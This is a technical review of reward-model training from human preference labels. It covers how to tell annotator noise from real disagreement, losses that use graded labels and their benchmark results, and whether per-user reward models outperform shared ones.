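Suppose each annotator answers the same question twice, giving Y₁ and Y₂, each 1 or −1. If the two answers are independent once we know who the person is, the average of their product for person z is m(z)². Averaging over people gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] = \mathbb{E}[m(z)^2] = \mu^2 + \tau$$

so τ is the covariance of the two answers. It also has a simple interpretation. Two labels differ with probability (1 − the average of their product)/2. That is (1 − μ²)/2 for two different people and (1 − μ² − τ)/2 for the same person asked twice. Therefore

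$$\tau = 2 \times (\text{disagreement between people} - \text{disagreement with oneself})$$

With a 60/40 split, two random people disagree 48% of the time. If people also reverse their own answers 48% of the time, there is no persistent disagreement. τ is 0.96 if they never reverse their answers and 0.56 if they reverse them 20% of the time.

Asking people the same question repeatedly can't separate wavering from indifference, because both produce random answers. Letting people decline to choose can, since the share who decline is α. But abstentions alone can't separate wavering from groups that firmly disagree, so a developer who wants to estimate both τ and α needs repeat questions and abstentions.

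By the paper's worst-case bound, estimating τ for a single pair with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 repeated answers and 36,000 ordinary labels. In the paper's simulations, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each richer kind were enough to choose reliably between correcting labels, personalising, and asking the user.

A developer can estimate the average τ over many pairs with far fewer labels per pair. For each pair in a sample, one annotator answers twice and another answers once. Because the formula for τ is a difference, averaging that difference over the pairs gives the average τ. A thousand pairs would usually give this to within about 0.1, though the average could hide a few very divisive topics.

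All the paper's tests use synthetic data that satisfy its assumptions. Real annotators may remember their earlier answers. Their answers would then match too often, and the developer would mistake careless answers for firm preferences. Waiting longer before repeating a question reduces this problem, but annotators whose tastes have changed in the meantime will look inconsistent. Annotators forced to choose may favour the shorter or first response instead of choosing at random, which would also distort μ.

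The theorem also separates stable answers from unstable ones, which isn't quite the same as separating taste from error. An annotator who knows no chemistry may prefer the same wrong answer every time, and this adds to τ. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three would give the same answers if asked again, but they are answering different questions, so the developer should fix the instructions before personalising anything.

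Collecting labels from more people doesn't separate error from lasting disagreement. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that with three or more informative annotators, the pattern of agreement among them reveals how accurate each one is. But the derivation assumes one true label behind their answers, so someone with consistent minority tastes looks like a bad annotator.

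### Three-way choices and response times

When each person gives only one label, even labels on many different pairs may not reveal the camps, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half of all users have the feature weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. Their preferences cancel out on every pair, so the pooled labels split 50/50. The same would happen with any other value of β, or if nobody cared about the features at all.

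Asking each person to choose the best of three responses solves this. Suppose the responses differ only in formality, scoring 1, 0 and −1 on it, and the two camps weight formality at 3 and −3. Each camp usually picks one of the extremes, so only 4.7% of people choose the middle response, compared with 33% if nobody cared about formality. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features, responses that vary enough, and Bradley-Terry randomness in people's choices.

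The method sorts users into types and trains a model for each type. It was tested with one label per user on simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites.

| Accuracy for | One model for all | Types from pairs | Types from triples | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality 1 | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
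| Personality 3 | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Triples improved accuracy for the two opposite groups but lowered it slightly for the third. For the opposite groups, accuracy was still far below what it would be if the developer knew each user's type. Some of the gain may not come from identifying types, because a choice among three responses carries more information than a choice between two. Annotators would also have to read an extra response.

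Response times are another option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses the drift-diffusion model from the previous section to derive a weight for each response time. The weighted choices average to the population's true average preference, even if people differ and each answers only once, so this method avoids the Borda problem.

Under the same model, response times should also help explain a 50/50 split. In the units used earlier, people with a reward gap of 4 take 0.12 on average, and people with no preference take 0.25. Quick answers that split evenly therefore suggest two groups with strong, opposing preferences. But careless annotators who click at random are also quick. The paper rules them out by assuming that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. Its real-world test used choices about when to receive a reward, not chatbot responses,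 and standard preference datasets don't record response times.

### When correction erases a minority

Noise-correcting losses need an assumed flip rate e, and the wrong value can do real damage. If a share p̃ of the recorded labels favours A, correction infers that careful annotators would choose A with probability

$$p = \frac{\tilde p - e}{1-2e}$$

The table applies this to a 60/40 split.

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected preference for A | Reward gap |
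|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 66.7% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 40% | 100% | infinite |

If 60% of votes favor A and the assumed labeling error rate is 40%, the corrected share preferring A is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 1, so the correction treats every vote for B as a mistake. This is right if all annotators prefer A and mislabel 40% of pairs, but if 40% of people really prefer B, the correction discards their preference.

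A developer can't detect this by looking at more pairs. Suppose the majority's reward gap on a pair is Δ and a 40% minority has exactly the opposite tastes. The share of labels for A is then

$$0.6\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.4\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is also the formula for a unanimous population with a 40% flip rate. The two are identical on every pair. A developer who tuned e to fit held-out labels would settle on 0.4 and get an excellent fit. Real minorities agree with the majority about most things, so a single flip rate would fit them less well. But a method that estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, like that of Xu and colleagues, could learn which subjects divide people and discount the minority on exactly those.

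On a single prompt, correction may not change the chatbot's behaviour much, because even the uncorrected reward gap can make it write A almost every time, as in the first 60/40 example. The greater loss is that the developer can no longer use a small gap as a possible sign that the prompt is contested.

Personalising when the disagreement is random is also a mistake. Suppose every user picks A 60% of the time, and the developer collects three labels from each user and gives that user the response they chose more often. About 35% of users will choose B at least twice and so get B, although they usually prefer A. Users then get the response they want 53% of the time, compared with 60% if everyone got A.

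### Why annotators disagree in real datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where three to five people rate each response from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded examples with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it would have missed many of these pairs.

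The team drew up categories for the causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, and three authors then checked their agreement on 50 more. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
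| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. The table makes it hard to believe that nearly all of it is noise. But they inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators again. The category for errors covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. No category covers inattentive annotators, and when one response is longer, a careless click looks the same as a preference about length.

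Annotators can also disagree because a request is unclear. If two annotators read a prompt in different but reasonable ways, both may still want the response that fits what the user meant. Asking the user to clarify would help more than correction or personalisation.

Repeat labels are scarce, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports some. Participants chose between two chatbot responses to a question they had asked in the past, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

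If each participant had a firm preference and every change of answer was a reversal, 68% would imply a flip rate of 20%, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 is 0.32, the share of answers that changed. The true rate of reversals is probably lower, since participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. The figure is also rough because there were only ten participants. We can't calculate τ from it, because each participant judged responses to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pairs. We also can't take the missing rate of agreement between people from another dataset. Using the rate for InstructGPT's labelers, for example, would give a negative τ, which is impossible.

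Ties may explain much of the apparent disagreement between annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators compared AI-generated research ideas and could call them equal. Two annotators gave the same answer in 44% of cases and picked opposite winners in only 10%. In the other 46%, one had a preference and the other saw a tie. Forcing a choice would have turned many of these cases into disagreements. Everyday chatbot responses may be easier to compare than research ideas, but they can also be equally good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several responses are acceptable, it isn't clear what a pooled preference measures.

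### Which data would settle a given case

The data a developer needs depend on which explanations they want to tell apart. The table lists the tests above along with others that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

| Data to collect | What they help to reveal |
|---|---|
| The same question to the same person, days apart | Random errors and people with no real opinion |
| The same question to different people as well | How much disagreement is persistent |
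| An option to call a tie or decline | Indifference hidden by forced choices |
| The same question in different words | Preferences that depend on the wording |
| Responses in random order | Annotators who take the first acceptable response |
| Several related questions to each annotator | Different readings of words such as "helpful" |
| The same question after the annotator sees the relevant facts | Consistent mistakes |

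If annotators split 60/40 between a short and a long answer about mixing two medicines, the developer could ask some of them again a week later, with a tie option. If many reverse their choice, correcting for noise is reasonable. If many call it a tie, the reward model can learn little from the pair. If most stick to their choice, the developer could show them a pharmacist's assessment of both answers and ask once more. People who then switch had been making the same mistake each time, and a per-user reward model would have learned to repeat it. Personalisation makes sense for people who still prefer the short answer when they know what it leaves out, provided that the short answer is safe.

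## Whether graded labels train better reward models

It is hard to tell how much graded labels improve a reward model, because studies that change the labels usually change the loss too, and sometimes the annotation quality.

### Ways to use degree in training

The most direct method is regression. Annotators rate each response separately, and the reward model learns to predict the rating s by minimising

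$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

Regression represents "much better" as two ratings that are far apart. As with prices in CDPO, the ratings set a target for the reward gap, so for ratings of 4 and 1 the target is 3. The method treats every step on the rating scale as equal.

The other methods use comparisons. Write Δ for the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one, so that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −ln σ(Δ). Meta's Llama 2 team put a margin m inside it:

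$$-\ln\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

A typical choice is m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm, which gives the scaled loss:

$$-m\,\ln\sigma(\Delta)$$

This has the same effect as putting each "much better" pair into the data three times, so a minority of annotators can outweigh the majority. If 60% of annotators call A slightly better and 40% call B much better, B's total weight is 1.2 against 0.6 for A, and the fitted reward favours B at odds of 2 to 1.

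A third option gives each degree a probability p, such as 95% for "much better" and 75% for "slightly better", and uses it as a soft label:

$$-p\,\ln\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\,\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is the label smoothing used against label noise, except that p depends on the label. The loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94 for "much better" and 1.10 for "slightly better".

With margins, weights and soft labels, the developer has to choose the numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns them from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each label. With positive thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, the probabilities of the three degrees are

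$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{slightly better}) &= \sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_1-\Delta)\\
P(\text{better}) &= \sigma(\zeta_3-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta)\\
P(\text{much better}) &= \sigma(\Delta-\zeta_3)
\end{aligned}$$

Three negative thresholds do the same for the opposite preference, and ties fall in the middle. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded label, and training fits the reward model and the thresholds together. For a "much better" label, this is exactly the margin loss, with ζ₃ as a learned margin. A "slightly better" label moves the gap towards the midpoint between ζ₁ and ζ₂.

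The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the reward gap wider. Negative numbers mean the label narrows the gap. The ordinal row uses example thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

| Loss | Gap is 0: "slightly better" | "much better" | Gap is 3: "slightly better" | "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
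| Soft label | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.44 | 0.92 | −0.74 | 0.38 |

The margin and scaled losses always widen the gap between the two responses' rewards, even when the label is only "slightly better". Soft labels and ordinal regression can also narrow the gap when it is too large for the label.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

Until October 2024, no public dataset had suitable versions of both the ratings needed for regression and the comparisons needed for Bradley-Terry training for the same responses. Wang and colleagues released one that month by adding comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings. The annotators had rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which response was better and by how much. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie.

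The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs and averages accuracy over four categories.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
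| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The last score was the best on the public leaderboard at the time. Of its 2.6-point gain over plain Bradley-Terry, 1.2 points came from using preference strength as a weight and 1.0 from training on ratings first. The other 0.4 came from extrapolation, which moves the model's parameters further in the direction training had already taken them and uses no extra labels. The same strength labels did not improve the score when the team used them as margins.

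These differences are small, and with 2,985 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of at least half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

Preference strength made even less difference when the team trained language models directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. A language model trained by reinforcement learning against the best reward model scored 85.0.

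Comparisons seem to pick up differences that a five-point scale misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The team also reports that turning differences in ratings into preferences gave relatively poor data for Bradley-Terry training.

But the 45.5% may be partly due to chance. The team took the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. If annotators had no preference and each marked one response at random as "slightly better", this procedure would still produce a preference in 25% of pairs with three annotators, 63% with four and 100% with five. We can't tell how much of the 45.5% reflects real preferences without knowing how many annotators judged each of the equally rated pairs.

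### Regression across 40 base models

In May 2025, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues repeated the comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* with 40 smaller language models, from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the HelpSteer2 ratings for regression and only the winners from HelpSteer2-Preference for Bradley-Terry. Regression did better on 37 of the 40 models. Its average RewardBench score was 75.6, against 62.6 for Bradley-Terry.

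Much of the 13-point gap probably reflects poor Bradley-Terry training. The team trained the Bradley-Terry models for one pass over the data and the regression models for two, and saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry. One model with 10 billion parameters scored 57.7 with Bradley-Terry, below the 61.6 of a model with half a billion. The regression models also had five ratings per response, and the team chose how to combine them by testing combinations on comparison data.

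Another result suggests that Bradley-Terry can do far better on these data. Ahrabian and colleagues got a Bradley-Terry score of 62.1 with Tulu-3-8B-SFT as the base model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that plain Bradley-Terry, with the same base model and also trained on HelpSteer2, made 433 errors on RewardBench, which is about 85% correct. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the benchmark score weights its four categories equally, but the weighting is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

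Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the two methods may perform equally well at 70 billion parameters because the gap was smaller for stronger models. Their table only weakly supports this, since the gap was 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B but 16 for Gemma-2-9B, the strongest model in the regression test. A safer conclusion is that regression was easier to train with a small dataset and a fixed recipe, which is an advantage for developers who can't do much tuning.

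### Ordinal regression against simpler losses

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares three ordinal methods with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The team trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of 12 comparisons. The symmetric version assumes that "much better" means the same whichever response wins, so each negative threshold mirrors a positive one. The table averages the paper's scores over the base models and datasets.

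| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best result, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

The symmetric version has the best average on both benchmarks, but the other two ordinal methods score below the scaled and margin losses. A developer who tried all three simpler losses and kept the best one for each setting would average only 0.2 points below the symmetric version. In one setting, the symmetric version ties for last place.

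The all-threshold method adds up a penalty for each threshold, based on which side of it the gap falls. Its weak results may simply be due to the formula, which, as printed, gives a tie and a "slightly better" label for the first response the same target interval and so treats them identically. The code may differ from the paper.

The headline result comes from a separate comparison with plain Bradley-Terry, using one base model and one dataset. The symmetric ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the plain model's 433. Some of the improvement may come from ties, which ordinal regression can learn from. A plain Bradley-Terry model has to drop tied pairs or pick a winner arbitrarily. The HelpSteer2 training set in *Beyond Binary Preferences* has 8,677 pairs, apparently including ties, while Wang and colleagues removed ties and other unclear pairs, leaving 6,766 for training.

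The paper also reports that errors became much less severe with ordinal regression. When a model ranked the wrong response higher, that response led by an average of 3.83 for Bradley-Terry and 0.50 for ordinal regression, a fall of 87%. But the size of the lead depends on the scale of the rewards, and dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by 7.6 would also have reduced its average to 0.50 without changing any ranking.

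The team's ordinal training limits the scale of the rewards by penalizing large thresholds. Without this penalty, a model that puts every training pair in the right interval could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all rewards and thresholds together, so both would grow without limit. Plain Bradley-Terry has no such penalty. Comparing the severity of the two models' errors would therefore require first putting them on the same scale, for example by dividing each model's errors by its average reward margin on the pairs it ranks correctly.

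### Can the models predict degree?

A reward model that has learned how strongly annotators prefer one response to another should be able to predict whether an annotator will choose "slightly better" or "much better". In its main text, *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that the symmetric model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time on validation data from the newer HelpSteer3 dataset. Its test table gives 29.7% for 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2. On those pairs, the prediction was within one level of the true label 72.5% of the time.

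About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs are ties and another 33% have a slight preference. If the test pairs have the same mix, a model that always predicted a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model has learned something about the strength of preferences, but on this dataset its exact predictions are not much more accurate than always predicting a tie.

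The team also fitted thresholds to already trained margin, scaled and soft-label models, to test whether the thresholds had to be learned during training. These models were exactly right only 11–16% of the time and within one level about 37–48% of the time, which is worse than always predicting a tie. This is probably because the team fitted the thresholds to pairs the reward models had been trained on. The margin model's exact accuracy was 29% on those pairs and 16% on new ones. Fitting the thresholds to held-out pairs would have been a fairer test.

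### What the noise tests reveal about degree

In one of the paper's noise tests, the team randomly moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. But the shifts were equally likely to go either way, so the test didn't include the one-directional bias of an annotator who exaggerates.

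A shift of one level also never reverses a preference, because "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better". Blurring the degree of every label therefore had no visible effect on the benchmark score. This may be a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the benchmark is barely sensitive to small differences in degree, or that they weren't needed to train the reward model.

In the second test, the team replaced labels with random ones.

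| Labels replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

A random label favors the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing half the labels with random ones reverses about 21% of preferences. The decline is fairly gradual, but the team ran these tests only on the symmetric ordinal model, so the results don't show that it withstands noise better than Bradley-Terry.

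These runs also show roughly how much scores vary. With shifted labels, the RewardBench average ranged from 80.8 to 84.6 with no clear pattern, and the team treats these scores as essentially unchanged. That 3.8-point range is wider than the 1.7-point gap between the symmetric ordinal loss and the scaled loss in the main results.

### Changing the loss and the labels separately

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses an ordinal scale for the reward model's output. The model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. If p_A(i) is the probability that response A deserves score i, the chance that A is better than B is

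$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{i=2}^{9} p_A(i)\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}p_B(j)$$

Training needs only binary labels, because it maximizes the probability that the recorded winner scores higher. When the team switched to the Bradley-Terry loss with the same 32-billion-parameter base model, results fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four benchmarks. Changing the loss can therefore shift results by about as much as other studies credit to graded labels.

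The team then added labels that called each response good, normal or bad. A "good" label trains the model to put its probability on scores 7 to 9. In a role-play test, they trained models with and without these labels, so the effects of the loss and the labels can be examined separately. Each model's test score is the average of four measures of how well it ranks responses.

| Training data | Loss | Winners only | With quality labels |
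|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 64.2 (margin) |
| Role-play | Ordinal output | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Role-play and general | Bradley-Terry | 66.3 | 67.9 (margin) |
| Role-play and general | Ordinal output | 68.1 | 70.2 |

Quality labels added 0.7 to 2.1 points, and the ordinal output added 0.8 to 2.3. Together they added roughly the sum of their separate gains, so neither seems to replace the other. This is the clearest evidence here that graded labels themselves help, though three of the four measures are based on the same three quality categories used in training.

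The result was different for general data, where an AI model made the quality labels and people made only simple corrections. Adding these labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. The team attributes this to label noise, which is plausible because more detailed manual labels helped in role-play, but the two tests also covered different subjects.

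Quality labels may be more useful for giving scores a fixed meaning. Training with them moved the model's scores towards 7–9 for good responses and 1–3 for bad ones. Regression has a similar advantage. Wang and colleagues recommend it for filtering training data because a predicted rating of 4 means "perfectly helpful" on any prompt. The rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model have no such fixed meaning and ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

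### How much depends on the data

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 graded pairs for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and used the scaled loss throughout, so their results show how much the data can matter when the loss stays the same. On RM-Bench, a reward model trained on the code pairs scored 73.5, one trained on the multilingual pairs scored 82.4, and one trained on all the data scored only 78.5. The 9-point gap between the code and multilingual models is several times the difference between the better losses in the studies above.

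The labels also differed between the two annotation companies. One company's annotators labelled the general, science and code pairs, and their most common label was "better" for one side or the other. The other company's annotators labelled the multilingual pairs, and their labels most often averaged to a tie. The team suggests that the companies may have trained annotators to give stronger or weaker judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the companies used the scale differently, a single set of margins or thresholds would be wrong for at least one of them. Learning separate thresholds for each company, or for each annotator with enough labels, would help.

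By 2025 the top models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, and the team said the benchmark was no longer relevant for comparing them. It also contains accidental clues, such as different formatting for right and wrong answers in the mathematics pairs. The team preferred RM-Bench, but a high score there didn't guarantee a better language model. They used three reward models to train the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard before this training.

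| Reward model | RM-Bench | Arena-Hard after training |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs from HelpSteer3 | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual pairs from HelpSteer3 | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| Best model from HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest language model of the three. The training prompts also differed, so the reward models may not be the only cause. Still, a gain of one or two points on a reward benchmark is weak evidence that graded labels will improve a chatbot.

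### An experiment to separate the effects

A developer could measure the effect of the label format by randomly assigning annotators to give either binary or graded labels for the same pairs. Wang and colleagues had the same people rate the responses first and then compare them, so the comparisons may partly repeat the ratings. Graded labels also affected the training data for their plain Bradley-Terry model, because the team used preference strength to decide which pairs to remove.

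To measure how much the strength labels help, the developer could keep the winners and the loss the same and shuffle the strengths between pairs, as suggested earlier for CDPO's prices. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar control, with random strengths, in their MultiPref experiments. The developer could then measure the effect of the loss by comparing several losses on the real strengths. Each loss would need several training runs and its own tuning, since even for plain Bradley-Terry, Kaufmann and colleagues found that two passes over the data worked better on one test and three on another.

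The developer could also vary annotation quality, using one label per pair in one condition and the average of three in another. Both conditions should use the same pairs. For HelpSteer2-Preference, averaging and filtering raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, but part of that increase came from discarding the pairs on which people disagreed most.

The test also has to depend on how much better one response is than another. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench don't test trade-offs between prompts. Annotators could judge which of two improvements on different prompts matters more, such as a corrected drug dose or a better opening line for a speech. A reward model that has learned degree from its labels should give the larger reward gap to the improvement they choose.

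## Whether per-user reward models beat a shared one

A per-user reward model can outscore a shared one for reasons unrelated to personalisation, such as better training or a stronger base model. The cleanest test is to fit a per-user model, switch off only its personal part, and check whether it predicts new choices less accurately. Researchers rarely run this test on real people's choices, and a team that did in November 2026 found no difference.

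### Results on real people's choices

Two of the main data sources are PRISM, whose participants discussed controversial topics and questions of value with chatbots, and PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues released with SynthesizeMe. PersonalRewardBench takes difficult cases from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and none of its test users appear in the training data.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used PersonalRewardBench. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used data from 38 active Chatbot Arena users and 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM and Community Alignment, which has data from 15,000 people in five countries. The table shows how many choices the models predicted correctly. The users were new to the models in every row except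 the last.

| Data | Labels per user | Best shared model | Best personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, difficult cases | Usually 5 to 15 | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, difficult cases | Usually 5 to 15 | 51.9% | 59.6% |
| Chatbot Arena, active users | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| Community Alignment | About 135 | 67% | 67% |

The first two rows come from EpiPersona, which turns a person's past choices into a few codes from a shared codebook and combines them with the current conversation. These results used a base model with 3 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead fell from 3.6 points to 1.4 on PRISM and from 7.6 to 3.4 on Chatbot Arena. The Chatbot Arena test set has 284 pairs, so its margin of error is more than 5 points.

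The shared baseline was also weak. A language model given no information about the user correctly predicted 64.4% of the same Chatbot Arena choices, more than any of the trained reward models. Adding EpiPersona's description of the user raised this to 66.1%, a gain within the margin of error. On PRISM, the descriptions raised accuracy from 56.3% to 59.4%, which is more convincing. But Zhang and colleagues had trained the system that wrote the descriptions on PRISM choices, so it may partly have learned what PRISM participants like in general. Giving the language model another user's description would have tested this.

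PerSPL has a similar problem, because one of its two shared baselines was not strong. The method predicts which unlabelled responses each user would like and adds its confident predictions to the training data. On the Reddit summaries, it beat both baselines by more than 5 points. One baseline was Skywork, a public reward model used as released, and the other was a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled labels. The fitted model was the weaker choice. It did no better than Skywork, its accuracy varied a good deal between training runs, and on a simulated test it did 4 points worse than Skywork.

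The training method also made a large difference. Without the unlabelled responses, PerSPL uses the same labels and the same form of reward model as LoRe. Yet for Reddit users in the training data, it correctly predicted 69.5% of choices, compared with 65.3% for LoRe. That 4.2-point gap makes up most of PerSPL's lead over the shared models. In their main ablations, Xu and colleagues never gave every user the same weights, so the results don't show how much the personal weights contributed.

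Eldagla and colleagues isolated the personal part. They split user u's weights into a shared term and a personal one:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V\,(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers that a frozen reward model computes for a response, V turns that list into a few shared features, w̄ is the set of weights all users share, and δ_u is how user u's weights differ from w̄. Setting every δ_u to zero gives an ordinary shared model.

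Adding per-user terms to a shared reward model changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points (standard deviation 0.19) for 200 users in the Community Alignment dataset. The terms didn't help even for the 37 users with at least 250 labelled pairs, or without the penalty that keeps the terms small. For 60 new users, fitting the terms to five labels lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. With more labels, the per-user model matched the shared model's accuracy but never exceeded it. Per-user terms also showed no reliable benefit on the PRISM dataset.

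The full model beat the original reward model by 3 points, but the whole gain came from the shared term. Comparing only those two models would have wrongly suggested that personalisation helped.

A method may also find no personal differences because it can't detect them. To check, the team altered PRISM's response data so that two groups of users had opposite tastes. Personal models then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a shared model. The method can therefore detect strong differences, but the team acknowledges that it could miss weaker ones or ones that the frozen model's numbers don't capture.

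The same paper casts doubt on the ten-point gain that LoRe reported on PRISM. In the released code, the chosen response was plain text, but the rejected one was formatted as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by punctuation alone. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. Bose and colleagues told Eldagla's group privately that the bug had affected the published results.

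### How much could personalisation add?

Dong and colleagues point out that personalisation can help most when a shared model predicts a person's choices much less accurately than that person's consistency would allow. In their comparison of eight methods, the only real users were the five annotators who had labelled the most Reddit summaries. Each agreed with the group's majority 81–87% of the time, a figure that apparently counts the annotator's own vote. On these data, one method did worse than the rest, which performed about equally well. The methods differed by as much as 36% only on simulated users who strongly disagreed.

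A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore have been right more than 80% of the time for each of these annotators. The best models in PerSPL's test reached only about 70% accuracy on the same kind of data, though with different annotators. Improving shared models may help more here than personalisation.

People's consistency also limits how well a model can predict their choices. In *DRACULA* (2026), users chose what they wanted an AI research assistant to do and later chose again. Predictions were scored by F1, which combines missed choices and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions. Users' later choices predicted their first ones with a score of 0.672, while GPT-5 scored 0.664 when given the user's history. Consistency ranged from 0.434 for one user to 0.945 for another, and GPT-5 had the most room to improve on the consistent users.

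A personal model that learned someone's usual preference could predict their choices more accurately than their own earlier answers do. Someone who picks A over B 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether reward models can work out what a particular person wants from an answer. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that also contains each person's earlier posts and a list of about five things they wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the team used the ten most relevant items from the person's history as a profile.

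Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two responses, one that covered the points on the list and one that avoided them. Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the team regenerated those with problems. The chosen responses averaged more than 4.8 for covering what the person wanted, and the rejected ones averaged less than 1.5.

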